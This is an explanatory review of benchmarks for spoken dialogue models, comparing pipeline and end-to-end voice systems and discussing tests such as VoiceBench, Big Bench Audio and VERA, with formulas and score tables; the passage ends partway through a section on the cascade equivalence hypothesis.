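# Benchmarks for spoken dialogue models: what they measure beyond the transcript

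## Spoken dialogue models and how they used to be tested

A spoken dialogue model is an AI system that takes speech in and gives speech back. Customer-service lines and chatbot voice modes use such systems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reported that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including those using dictation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. For a text chatbot, both the items and the answers are text. Speech also carries paralinguistic cues, such as emotion, emphasis, speed, pitch, accent, and the speaker's apparent age. A transcript keeps the words but drops nearly all of these cues, so a test that scores a voice system on transcripts alone may miss what distinguishes speech from text.

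### Two ways to build a voice system

*WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says "My life is a mess" in an exhausted tone. According to the paper, a good reply says something comforting in a gentle voice.

A pipeline, or cascade, handles this with three separate programs. First, speech recognition (ASR) turns the audio into text. If it works well, it outputs "My life is a mess", without the slow pace, the flat pitch, the sigh before the first word, or any vocal clue to the speaker's age or accent. A text language model, the same kind that runs a chatbot, then writes a reply to those words. It may do quite well, because the words alone are a complaint and "I'm sorry, what's been going on?" would suit them. But a user who laughs while saying the same sentence after losing her keys again produces the same transcript, so the model has no basis for replying to her differently.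 Finally, speech synthesis (TTS) reads the reply aloud. In the simplest version it has only the reply's text, so any gentleness has to come from how such sentences usually sound in its training recordings.

In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) list two faults of older pipelines. The pipelines ignored tone and pacing, and they were slow because each program had to wait for the one before it.

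An end-to-end spoken dialogue model takes in audio and produces audio without a separate recognition step. *S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three parts in most current models: a speech encoder, a text language model as the backbone, and a speech decoder. The encoder converts sound into a form the backbone can process, either discrete units (a sort of alphabet of sounds) or continuous sequences of numbers. Both forms can preserve an exhausted user's pace and pitch. The decoder turns the backbone's output into the sound of the reply, so one system determines both the words and the voice.

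Such a model could keep all of that, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will. Many of the encoders come from Whisper, a speech recognition model trained to get the words right. The backbone was trained on text well before it was trained on audio, and further training may teach it to respond to the words and ignore the rest. In direct comparisons, some end-to-end models behave much like pipelines.

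### A blurred border

Builders of pipelines can recover part of what speech recognition loses. Li and colleagues mention programs such as Emotion2Vec, which extract emotion from the audio, so that a label like "tired" can accompany the transcript. ElevenLabs' *Cascaded vs Fused Models* describes a different approach, in which the language model sends the synthesis program a direction, such as "reassuringly", along with the words. The direction still comes from the text, so the woman who was laughing about her keys gets the reassuring voice too.

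ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and voice agents, sorts current systems into five designs. Its own products use the second, so its low opinion of the last two deserves somewhat less weight. The classification is still useful, and the example of the exhausted user shows how the designs differ.

| Design | What reaches the language model | What shapes the sound of the reply |
|---|---|---|
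| Basic pipeline | The words "My life is a mess" | The synthesis program, from the reply's text |
| Pipeline with delivery directions | The same words | The synthesis program, following a direction such as "reassuringly" |
| Hybrid | Acoustic features of the speech, as numbers | A separate synthesis program |
| End-to-end, one turn at a time | The speech, once the user has stopped | The same model |
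| End-to-end, full-duplex | The speech as it arrives, even while the model is talking | The same model |

OpenAI's voice products have used three of the designs in the table. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models together. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model that waited for the user to finish speaking. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. Like the original ChatGPT Voice, it can use more than one model. When a question needs search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live hands the task to a separate model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until a result returns.

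The setup determines what the second model receives. OpenAI's developer documentation describes one mode in which the developer's application writes the request from call transcripts that may contain mistakes. If the exhausted user asks for a plan to get out of the mess and GPT-Live delegates the planning in this mode, the planning model works from text and gets information about the exhaustion only if the application has some way to note it. The voice model can still speak the finished plan gently because it received the audio.

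OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 substantially outperforms Advanced Voice Mode on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. A GPT-Live-1 score measures the voice model together with the text model behind it, which was GPT-5.5 Instant in one of the evaluated settings and GPT-5.5 Thinking in the others. Much of the gain on science questions probably comes from those text models.

In October 2026, ElevenLabs launched Eleven Realtime and sold it as a speech-to-speech model. In the company's announcement, *Introducing Eleven Realtime*, Kim (2026) says that the product is a cascade whose components ElevenLabs tuned together. Kim argues that the name fits because customers send audio, get audio back and call only one model, and because the product can appear on the same leaderboards as end-to-end models. Kim also counts the intermediate text as an advantage, because a developer can use it to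 check whether a bad reply came from a misheard word or a wrong decision.

The leaderboards mix end-to-end models with pipelines. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the independent testing firm ranks voice systems by human preference. Most entries in its arena are end-to-end models, but some are pipelines, and a note names the models inside each pipeline if the vendor discloses them. Without the note, a reader cannot tell from the label "speech-to-speech" whether the user's tone of voice reached the language model.

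### What the older tests measured

Before voice systems could hold an open conversation, researchers mostly tested their components. For speech recognition the standard measure is the word error rate. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) defines it by lining up the program's output with a correct transcript and counting the fewest word changes that turn one into the other:

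$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of omitted words, $I$ the number of added words, and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. If the program returns "My wife is a mess", it has made one substitution in five words, a word error rate of 20%. If it returns "My life is mess", it has made one omission, and the rate is again 20%, although only the first error would change the course of the conversation. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would like a measure that gives more weight to important words but have struggled to agree on one. In their chapter's example, from a recorded phone call, six substitutions, three additions and one omission against a correct transcript of 13 words give a rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a program can add any number of words that nobody spoke.

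Word error rate doesn't measure how a speaker sounds. A perfect transcript scores 0% whether the speaker was exhausted or laughing. Researchers also commonly remove or standardize "uh" and "um" before counting errors, which discards one of the few signs of hesitation that can appear in writing.

*SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) was a broader test, with ten tasks covering four aspects of speech. Four tasks concern content, such as recognizing words or spotting keywords. Three concern the speaker, such as judging whether two recordings come from the same person. Two concern meaning, namely the intent behind a command and the details in it, such as a place name. One concerns paralinguistic cues. The systems tested were encoders, models that turn speech into numbers and cannot reply to a speaker. Yang and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a small "prediction head" on its output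 for each task. If a simple head could perform the task, the encoder's output had to contain the necessary information.

SUPERB's one paralinguistic task was emotion recognition with four labels: neutral, happy, sad and angry. None of them covers exhaustion, so our speaker would have to be labeled sad or neutral. An encoder named wav2vec 2.0 Large reached a word error rate of 3.75% on read speech, but the same frozen encoder gave only 65.64% accuracy on emotion. Basic spectral features, with no learned encoder, gave 35.39%. The encoder therefore captured some information about the speaker's emotion, but much less reliably than the words. SUPERB could not test what a system would do with that information, because its first release left out every task in which a model generates speech. Li and colleagues call it unsuitable for spoken conversation for much the same reason.

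The next generation of models could follow instructions, so they could attempt new tasks without a trained add-on. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) describes its first version as the first benchmark for such models. That version had only classification tasks, in which the model picks from a set of labels. The second version expanded to 180 tasks, including some that are not classification.

Once models could produce whole answers, the cheapest way to grade them came from text chatbots. The researcher transcribes the answer, or takes the text that the model produces along with its audio, and gives it to a text judge, a language model that grades the written words. Jiang and colleagues compared eleven earlier benchmarks, nine of which scored text with a language model. One of the nine is VoiceBench, which Li and colleagues credit as the first benchmark for end-to-end spoken dialogue models.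 Several of the nine include vocal cues in the questions, so they can test whether a model picks up on a sad voice and chooses fitting words. They cannot test how the reply sounds, so "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting" earns full marks even when the model says it in a cheerful voice.

### Choices in the design of a test

de Seyssel and Dhekane (2025), in *Which Evaluation for Which Model?*, classify speech tests by what they measure, what the model must be able to do, and what the procedure demands in data, extra models or human raters. A test of interruptions, for example, makes sense only for a system that runs in real time. For spoken dialogue, four design decisions do most to settle what a score can mean.

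Benchmarks differ in where their input speech comes from. Synthetic speech is cheap and lets a designer change the tone of a sentence such as "My life is a mess" while keeping the words fixed. Artificial Analysis used it for Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 reasoning questions in 23 synthetic voices. But a synthetic "exhausted" voice may not sound exhausted, in which case a model is not wrong to ignore it. For the hand-made part of their benchmark, Jiang and colleagues synthesized the neutral items and used human recordings or existing collections of emotional speech for items with strong vocal cues.

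Tests also differ in length. A single turn is easy to control because every system gets identical input. In a longer conversation, the systems' replies differ, so the user's next line may have to differ too. A designer can fix the earlier turns in advance or have a simulated user respond live. Artificial Analysis uses a simulated user in its customer-service test, where a language model writes the caller's lines and a speech synthesis program speaks them.

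The designer must also decide whether to score the reply as text or as audio, and who does the scoring. A text judge receives only the words, while an audio judge, a model that grades the recording, also receives the sound but may not grade tone reliably. Human listeners are best placed to judge whether a voice sounds gentle, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Some tests need hardly any judgment. Most customer-service tasks in the Artificial Analysis test pass if the company's database ends up in the right state, regardless of how the agent sounded.

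### Measuring agreement and rank

Before a model replaces human raters, researchers check how often it agrees with them. Raw agreement flatters everyone, because two people flipping coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The term $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If two raters each choose between two replies, pick each side half the time, and agree on 80% of the pairs, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If both raters instead mark 90% of replies "acceptable", chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls slightly below zero even though they still agree on 80%. Jiang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human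 listeners on pairs of spoken replies and found 82.87% agreement, a kappa of 0.6553.

Pairwise choices can also produce a ranking. The usual tool is the Elo rating, which gives each system a number such that the gap between two numbers predicts who wins:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$E_A$ is the probability that listeners prefer system A to system B, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, each result moves the ratings by up to 32 points, in proportion to how unexpected it was. A system with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses. Artificial Analysis instead fits all the votes at once with a related statistical model.

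The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the scale has no fixed zero. Jiang and colleagues start every model at 1,000, while Artificial Analysis fixes GPT Realtime 1.5 at 1,000 and rates the others relative to it. A rating of 1,050 on one list therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1,050 on the other.

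## Text reasoning questions read aloud

A quick way to test whether a voice system can reason is to read aloud a test that researchers wrote for text chatbots. The correct answers and many text models' scores already exist, so anyone can compare voice systems with text ones. But researchers wrote these questions for readers and put everything needed to answer them into the words. The synthesized voice has no bearing on the answer, so a perfect transcript loses nothing that matters. In contrast, a transcript of someone wearily saying "My life is a mess" would omit the exhaustion in their voice.

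### From written question to spoken question

In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they converted text questions into spoken ones. Their benchmark, VERA, draws on five text tests, including the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

A language model first rejects any question that depends on a diagram, that makes a listener hold more than three or four things in mind, or that a speech synthesis program could not pronounce clearly. This removed only 5 of the 120 AIME problems. It removed 37 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, because they relied on things like chemical structures and circuit drawings.

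A second model rewrites what remains so that a program can read it aloud. "2024" becomes "twenty twenty-four", "≥" becomes "greater than or equal to", and H₂SO₄ becomes "H two S O four". The model also makes questions conversational, so "Find x when x² + 3x − 2 = 0" becomes a remark about an algebra problem followed by a request for help. Rewriting can damage a question. For example, someone who hears "the square root of x plus one" can't tell whether the root covers the one. Another model therefore scores each rewritten item from 0 to 10, and Lin and colleagues kept only items that scored at least 7 for preserving the reasoning. They also checked 200 of the final 2,931 items by hand and found the meaning and logic intact.

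Speech synthesis then produces the audio, and the voice system replies. A speech recognition program transcribes any spoken reply. For mathematics, a language model reverses the earlier rewriting, turning "f of sixteen equals fifty four" back into "f(16) = 54". Finally, a text judge compares the transcript with the correct answer. VERA's judge, GPT-4o, grades each answer three times and takes the majority verdict. It agreed with human graders on 97.8% of a sample of 1,000.

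How a benchmark filters its questions strongly affects what its score means. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) excluded mathematics and computer science as poorly suited to voice, and capped spoken questions at 30 seconds because some models could not handle longer audio. VERA's mathematics questions last 43.8 seconds on average. Many of the questions with the widest gaps between text and voice in VERA would therefore have been excluded from VoiceBench.

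### VoiceBench, VoxEval and URO-Bench

VoiceBench covers general knowledge, instruction following and safety. Its largest part, MMSU, has 3,074 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Chen and colleagues gave most systems the same questions twice, once as text and once as speech. They graded only written replies because some systems could not speak.

LLaMA-Omni, an end-to-end model built on the small text model Llama 3.1 8B, answered 59.0% of the written MMSU questions correctly but only 25.9% of the spoken ones, which is about what guessing would give. A pipeline with the same backbone scored 66.2% on the written questions and 62.4% on the spoken ones. LLaMA-Omni's written score shows that it had kept much of its backbone's knowledge, but it could hardly use that knowledge to answer spoken questions.

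Safety fell too. LLaMA-Omni refused 98.5% of harmful requests when they were written and 11.4% when they were spoken. VoiceBench detects refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the spoken figure may be low partly because the model failed to understand some requests and rambled.

The best voice system, GPT-4o-Audio, did far better, scoring 86.4 overall on spoken input, against 87.2 for a pipeline of Whisper and GPT-4o. Codesota's copy of the official *VoiceBench* leaderboard, as of March 2026, ranks an audio model, Ultravox-GLM-4P7, first with 88.9 and the GPT-4o pipeline third. The two systems use different underlying language models, so the ranking doesn't show whether direct audio input helped.

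Chen and colleagues also varied the speaker's speed, age, pitch and accent, added noise and echo, and inserted slips of the tongue, as in "What's the nocebo I mean, the placebo phenomenon?" Mispronunciations lowered the average score of six systems by about 20%, self-corrections by about 13%, and grammatical errors by less than 3%. In all of these tests a good system gives the same answer whoever is speaking, so one that recognized the words and ignored everything else about the voice would do very well.

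*VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) required spoken replies as well as spoken questions. It converted MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, to speech, including its mathematics, and matched transcripts of the replies to the correct options. Most of the end-to-end models scored below chance, far behind a pipeline of Whisper and a Llama model. A system that guessed an option every time would score around chance, so the lower scores suggest that many replies contained no usable option.

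*URO-Bench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 40 test sets in a basic and a "pro" track. The sets cover understanding, reasoning and oral conversation, including several languages, multi-turn conversations and vocal cues. According to *CoSTA* (2026), which reports results on 12 of the sets, a speech recognition program transcribes the reply and GPT-4o mini scores the transcript. A separate program, UTMOS, predicts how highly listeners would rate the audio for clarity, naturalness and fluency. URO-Bench therefore assesses the general sound quality of a reply, but not whether its tone suits the user.

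Yan and colleagues found that open-source models handled everyday questions fairly well but followed instructions less reliably than their backbone language models. The models also showed catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training.

### Big Bench Audio

Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced the 1,000 questions in 23 synthetic voices. They come from BIG-Bench Hard, a text test of reasoning, and fall into four categories of 250:

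- **Formal Fallacies** gives premises about who is whose friend, workmate or half-sister, and the system decides whether a conclusion follows.
- **Navigate** gives walking directions. After ten steps, a turn around, four steps and six more steps, the walker is back at the start, so the answer is yes.
- **Object Counting** lists possessions and asks how many are of one kind. Someone who owned two apples, a chair and three plums, for instance, would have five fruits.
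- **Web of Lies** gives a chain of people who each call the previous one honest or a liar, and the system works out whether the last one tells the truth.

To catch faulty recordings, Artificial Analysis transcribed each one, counted the character edits needed to turn the transcript into the original text, and reviewed doubtful cases by hand. Whisper transcribes the voice systems' replies, and a text judge grades the transcripts. The judge is told to accept a misspelled name, such as "Lida" for "Leda", because a transcript can't show which spelling the speaker meant.

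The first results, from December 2024, covered four arrangements. GPT-4o scored 92% when it read the questions and wrote its answers. Its voice version, GPT-4o Realtime, scored 74% with written questions and spoken answers, and 66% when the questions were spoken too. Spoken answers therefore accounted for 18 of the 26 points lost, and spoken questions for the other 8. The text and voice versions are different models, so speech may not account for the whole loss. A pipeline of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesis program did almost as well as GPT-4o alone. It had the advantage that GPT-4o could write out its working before any speech was produced.

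Scores then rose quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the models as tightly clustered at the top, with xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 leading at 97.1%. By late 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* was 99.8%.

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis began counting questions that a model failed to answer as wrong instead of leaving them out of the calculation, which lowers scores. In May 2026, it changed the judge to spot correct final answers in long replies more reliably, which probably raises them. Neither change is likely to explain most of a thirty-point rise, because two OpenAI voice models from 2024 still score 54.3% and 68.9% on the late-2026 leaderboard.

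Results for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 are easier to interpret, because developers can set how much the model reasons before it answers. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports a score of 96.6% at high effort, with 2.33 seconds to the first audio, and 71.8% at minimal effort, with 1.12 seconds. The questions, voices and model were the same, so the 25-point difference came from the reasoning setting. A model that could not understand the recordings would not have gained so much from more reasoning.

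Gaining those 25 points at first added about 1.2 seconds of delay. According to the same article, live conversation benefits from delays under half a second, so even the faster setting was slow. The late-2026 leaderboard lists the high setting at 1.14 seconds, almost the same as the minimal setting, and several newer systems are both faster and more accurate.

| System | When listed | Accuracy on Big Bench Audio | Time to first audio |
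|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal effort | May 2026 | 71.8% | 1.12 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high effort | May 2026 | 96.6% | 2.33 s |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | June 2026 | 97.1% | 1.25 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high effort | Late 2026 | 96.6% | 1.14 s |
| Gemini 4 Live, high effort | Late 2026 | 98.3% | 0.39 s |
| Phonic 1.1, high effort | Late 2026 | 99.5% | 0.80 s |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | Late 2026 | 99.7% | 8.83 s |
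| Ming-3.0-audio-flash | Late 2026 | 99.8% | 1.12 s |

Time to first audio is an imperfect measure of delay because any sound ends the measurement. GPT-Realtime-2 can open with a phrase such as "let me check that" while it continues reasoning. If a system does this during the test, its recorded delay falls even though the user waits just as long for the answer. This might partly explain why the high setting's delay halved, but a faster service could also explain the drop.

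### VERA and the voice reasoning gap

Lin and colleagues published VERA in September 2025, when the best voice models did little reasoning before they spoke. They wanted to measure how much accuracy a user gives up by talking to a system instead of typing. Their voice reasoning gap is the difference between two averages over a set of tasks:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_t[A_{\text{text}}(t)] - \mathbb{E}_t[A_{\text{voice}}(t)]$$

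Here $A_{\text{text}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{voice}}(t)$ are the best accuracies that text and voice systems can achieve on task $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over tasks. Nobody can observe the best achievable accuracy, so Lin and colleagues subtract a leading voice model's score from a leading text model's, using models from the same company where possible.

VERA has five tracks. The mathematics track uses the AIME, the science track uses GPQA Diamond, and the web track uses BrowseComp, whose questions normally take a long search through many web pages. The long-context track uses MRCR, in which a model must find one passage in a very long conversation, such as the second poem about nature, and repeat it exactly. Only the request is spoken, in about four seconds, and the model receives the conversation as a text document. The fifth track uses short factual questions from SimpleQA as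 a control, because they need little reasoning.

The study covered 12 voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT-realtime, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with native audio, Amazon's Nova Sonic, and open models such as Moshi and Qwen2.5-Omni. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-realtime, three text baselines from OpenAI, and LiveAnswer, Lin and colleagues' own pipeline. The average gives each track equal weight, so the 115 mathematics problems count as much as the 1,107 web questions.

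| Track (number of items) | GPT-realtime, voice | GPT-4o, text | GPT-5, low effort, text | GPT-5, high effort, text | LiveAnswer, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (115) | 6.1 | 10.4 | 74.8 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| Web (1,107) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| Science (161) | 13.0 | 21.7 | 42.2 | 50.3 | 31.7 |
| Long context (548) | 9.3 | 12.2 | 80.8 | 90.5 | 0.2 |
| Facts (1,000) | 27.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 31.0 |
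| Average | 11.3 | 16.5 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 27.0 |
| Seconds to first response | 2.69 | 1.04 | 4.54 | 35.9 | 10.50 |

GPT-realtime had the highest average of any voice system except LiveAnswer. It solved 7 of 115 mathematics problems, while GPT-5 at low effort solved 86. Eight of the 12 voice systems, including Nova Sonic, Moshi and Qwen2.5-Omni, solved none.

Lin and colleagues plot each system's accuracy against its time to first response. Among the voice systems that answer within 1.5 seconds, only Gemini gets near 10%, and the others stay below 2%. They call the empty corner of the plot, where fast and accurate systems would be, a "real-time reasoning desert". The text model GPT-4o had much the same trouble, averaging 16.5% with written answers that began after 1.04 seconds. The time axis mixes two measures, the time to the first written token for text models and the time to the first audio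 for speaking models.

LiveAnswer was an attempt to combine strong reasoning with quick responses by dividing the work between models. Microsoft's Azure service transcribes the question, and GPT-5 works on it with web search and a code interpreter. A faster model, Llama 3.3 70B, turns GPT-5's intermediate results into a running explanation, which Azure reads aloud. If GPT-5 takes a long time, Llama fills in with remarks such as "I'm still thinking about this". LiveAnswer solved 59.1% of the mathematics problems, almost ten times as many as GPT-realtime, but took about 10.5 seconds to respond.

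Most of that delay came from transcription, which took 9.68 seconds on average. The first audio followed 0.83 seconds later. Lin and colleagues suggest streaming recognition, which could remove much of the wait by transcribing while the user is still talking. The full reasoning and narration, however, averaged another 63.4 seconds.

### How the gap depends on the text baseline

On the five-track average, GPT-realtime trails GPT-5 at high effort by 42.7 points and GPT-4o by 5.2. The size of the gap between the company's voice and text models therefore depends heavily on which text model is used for comparison.

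GPT-5's scores differ between its two effort settings. Lin and colleagues report a gap of 40.4 points, measured from GPT-5 at low effort. The headline figure of 74.8% on mathematics is also from low effort, at which GPT-5 solved 86 of 115 problems, compared with 73 at high effort. With so few problems, the score on a single track can vary considerably between runs.

The baseline also affects which categories show the largest gap. Measured against GPT-5 at low effort, the gap is widest on long context (71.5 points) and mathematics (68.7) and much smaller on facts (20.9). Lin and colleagues read this as evidence that the gap grows with the complexity of the reasoning. Measured against GPT-4o, the gap is widest on facts (10.1 points) and science (8.7), and on mathematics it is 4.3 points, or five problems. The pattern they describe largely reflects the difference between a text model that reasons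 before it answers and one that doesn't.

GPT-4o is also an imperfect baseline. It solved so few mathematics problems that a voice model could not score much lower. Some of its lead over GPT-realtime on factual questions may come from its access to web search, which GPT-realtime apparently lacked.

Lin and colleagues considered giving the voice model the same questions as text. They rejected this more direct comparison because a voice model stays optimized for quick replies even when the input is written, so the result would mix the effect of speech with the effect of that optimization. But using GPT-5 as the baseline mixes the same two effects and adds a difference in reasoning training. The GPT-5 comparison was still useful to someone deciding in September 2025 whether to type a hard problem or say it aloud, because it showed the 40-point gap. A researcher who wants to measure the effect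 of speech itself would learn more from testing one model with both kinds of input, as in VoiceBench.

### The case for an architectural cause

Lin and colleagues write that they cannot isolate the causal effect of modality (speech or text) because the commercial systems they compare differ in design and training. They call the study a diagnostic description, not a controlled experiment, but still argue that the gap has an architectural cause.

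Lin and colleagues argue that a text model can work through a hard problem in something like drafts. It can try a method, find an error and start again before the user sees an answer. A voice model in a live conversation has to start talking almost at once, and it cannot take back a word the user has heard. If it opens with a bad approach to an AIME problem, the rest of the answer will probably follow that approach. It also has to generate its speech while it works on the problem. Lin and colleagues conclude that a voice system needs an internal workspace that it can edit, separate from the speech it sends out.

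Three results suggest that easier fixes don't work. Turning on the thinking mode in Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, raised its response time from 2.40 to 15.14 seconds, while its average accuracy fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. LiveAnswer used GPT-5 but scored 15.7 points lower than GPT-5 itself on mathematics. The clarity of a model's speech did not predict its accuracy, since models with word error rates from 7.9% to 19.8% all reasoned poorly.

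The Audio Flamingo result is weak evidence about whether more time to reason helps voice models. That model solved no mathematics problems in either mode, so it may have lacked the skill to benefit from more time. GPT-Realtime-2's gain of 25 points on Big Bench Audio shows that time to reason can help a voice model a lot, at least on easier questions.

LiveAnswer trails GPT-5 at low effort by 15.7 points, but it trails GPT-5 at high effort by only 4.4 points, or five problems. On the five-track average, it trails low-effort GPT-5 by 24.7 points, but 16.1 of those come from the long-context track, where it scored 0.2%. Without that track, the gap falls to 10.7 points. The long-context track requires an exact copy of a passage, so a narrator that paraphrases will fail it. Lin and colleagues suspect a fault specific to their system.

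Another problem with blaming the irreversible stream of speech is that Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Phi-4-multimodal averaged between 1.4% and 3.3% even though they reply in writing. A limited backbone is a likelier explanation for those scores. The paper makes a stronger claim in an appendix, where it attributes the drop to modality constraints "rather than model capacity", but the results do not support a claim that strong.

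The results do suggest that the designs fail in different ways. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers into 16 kinds of error. When wrong, GPT-realtime and Gemini tended to give complete, fluent answers. LiveAnswer more often contradicted itself or made unsupported claims, as one would expect if the narrator sometimes garbled what the reasoning model had worked out. Moshi often answered a different question.

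Speech input may lower a model's performance even without time pressure. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that a transcription of incoming speech can be recovered from the internal states of models trained on mixed speech and text. The models seem to turn speech into something like text before they work on it, yet they do worse with speech than with text. The paper suggests possible reasons to investigate, including transcription errors, the computation used for transcription, and the length of speech when a model represents it as many small units of sound.

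### Why one test is nearly full and the other nearly empty

GPT-realtime scored 11.3% on VERA. OpenAI's August 2025 version of GPT Realtime, almost certainly the same model, scored 83.3% on the Big Bench Audio leaderboard. Both benchmarks test spoken reasoning, so the 72-point difference must come mostly from the questions.

In three of Big Bench Audio's four categories there are only two possible answers. A coin would get 375 of the 1,000 questions right before it counted a single piece of fruit. The questions also contain all the facts the solver needs, and most require the model to keep track of only one changing thing: a position, a running total, or whether the last speaker was honest. A model that does this work as the question comes in has very little left to do at the end. (Moshi scores 4.4%, far below the coin, so it presumably gave no usable answer to most questions.)

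VERA's questions don't allow this. A guess at an AIME answer has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and the solver usually has to find a method before there is anything to keep track of. The web questions ask for information that a model can rarely recall, and even GPT-5 at high effort with web search scored only 16.4%, so a low score there, like a high score on Object Counting, is not very informative. The mathematics, science and long-context tracks separate systems best, since the strongest text models did well on them and the voice models did not.

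The VERA scores also come from older systems. Lin and colleagues tested systems from 2025, before voice models had the reasoning settings that pushed Big Bench Audio towards its ceiling, so the scores don't measure the abilities of GPT-Realtime-2 or Gemini 4 Live. Scores near 99% on Big Bench Audio don't show how the newer models would do on competition mathematics either. WavBench has harder reasoning items, but it is a separate test with its own scale.

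### Reasoning before or while speaking

The obvious way to bring a text model's reasoning into speech is to let the model finish reasoning before it starts speaking. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a range of end-to-end models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, work this way, and identifies the delay as a major bottleneck. A half-minute pause is easier to tolerate in text than on the phone, where the user may think the call has dropped.

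Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026), from Meta and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, note that a model that thinks before it speaks can stay silent for many seconds after a complex question. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, they try to shorten that silence.

In their alternative, the main model reasons in text while a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, produces one-sentence remarks for the user. The first remark acknowledges the question, and later ones mention a step the main model has reached. If the speech runs out while the main model is still working, the system generates another remark. When the reasoning ends, the system cancels any remarks still waiting and gives the answer. This removed most of the silence, and accuracy stayed close to that of the model that thinks first.

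The design resembles the one Lin and colleagues recommended, because the text reasoning can still be revised while the voice continues. It also resembles LiveAnswer, but Ao and colleagues trained the parts together and fed the spoken remarks back into the main model's context, so that the final answer would agree with what the user had already heard. This might prevent contradictions like those between LiveAnswer's reasoning and narration.

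*Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) has the same aim but uses a single model that alternates between reasoning and speech, working on the next step while its audio plays. Such systems, and GPT-Live with the text model behind it, would make a new run of VERA interesting. That run should record when the user receives the answer as well as when the first sound arrives, because Ao and colleagues' system would have an excellent time to first audio while the user still waited for the answer to a math question.

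### What the transcript leaves unmeasured

Eleven Realtime v1 Max scores 98.8% on Big Bench Audio, two points above GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort. Eleven Realtime is a pipeline, so a system can evidently get almost everything right on this test without access to the speaker's tone. The same is true of VERA, VoxEval and most of VoiceBench, but not of URO-Bench's sets on vocal cues.

Since May 2026, the judge for Big Bench Audio has been better at giving credit for a correct final answer in a long reply, even if the model talked through wrong answers first. This is a sensible way to grade reasoning, but a reply that argues for "invalid" and then settles on "valid" is a poor one for a listener, who can't skim to the last line. A caller who stopped listening halfway would leave with the wrong answer. A voice system can also read out a correct derivation too quickly or flatly for anyone to follow,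 without losing marks, as long as the transcript is legible.

A reasoning score alone seems to be a poor guide to how natural a system is to talk to. *Human or Machine?* (2026) compared speech-to-speech systems' accuracy on MMAU-Pro, an audio reasoning test with written answers, with how often people took the same systems for human in conversation. The correlation was 0.0456, close to zero. It was calculated only from systems that appear in both tests, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

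## Comparing end-to-end models with a pipeline built on the same language model

The gap that Lin and colleagues measured with VERA comes partly from the difference between two language models. Building the pipeline on the speech model's own backbone removes most of that difference. The two systems then have the same underlying knowledge and reasoning skills, and differ mainly in how the user's speech reaches the backbone. Billa (2026) ran this comparison in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* and concluded that in most uses current speech models are "expensive cascades".

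### The information that a transcript leaves out

Billa starts by defining how much a recording adds to its transcript for a given task:

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

Billa defines the acoustic surplus as $\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$, where $A$ is the audio, $T$ is the transcript that speech recognition makes from it, and $Y$ is the correct answer, such as the topic of a news story. The mutual information $I(A;Y)$ is the average amount by which the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer, and $I(T;Y)$ is the same quantity for the transcript. The surplus can't be negative, because the transcript comes from the audio and can't contain more information about the answer.

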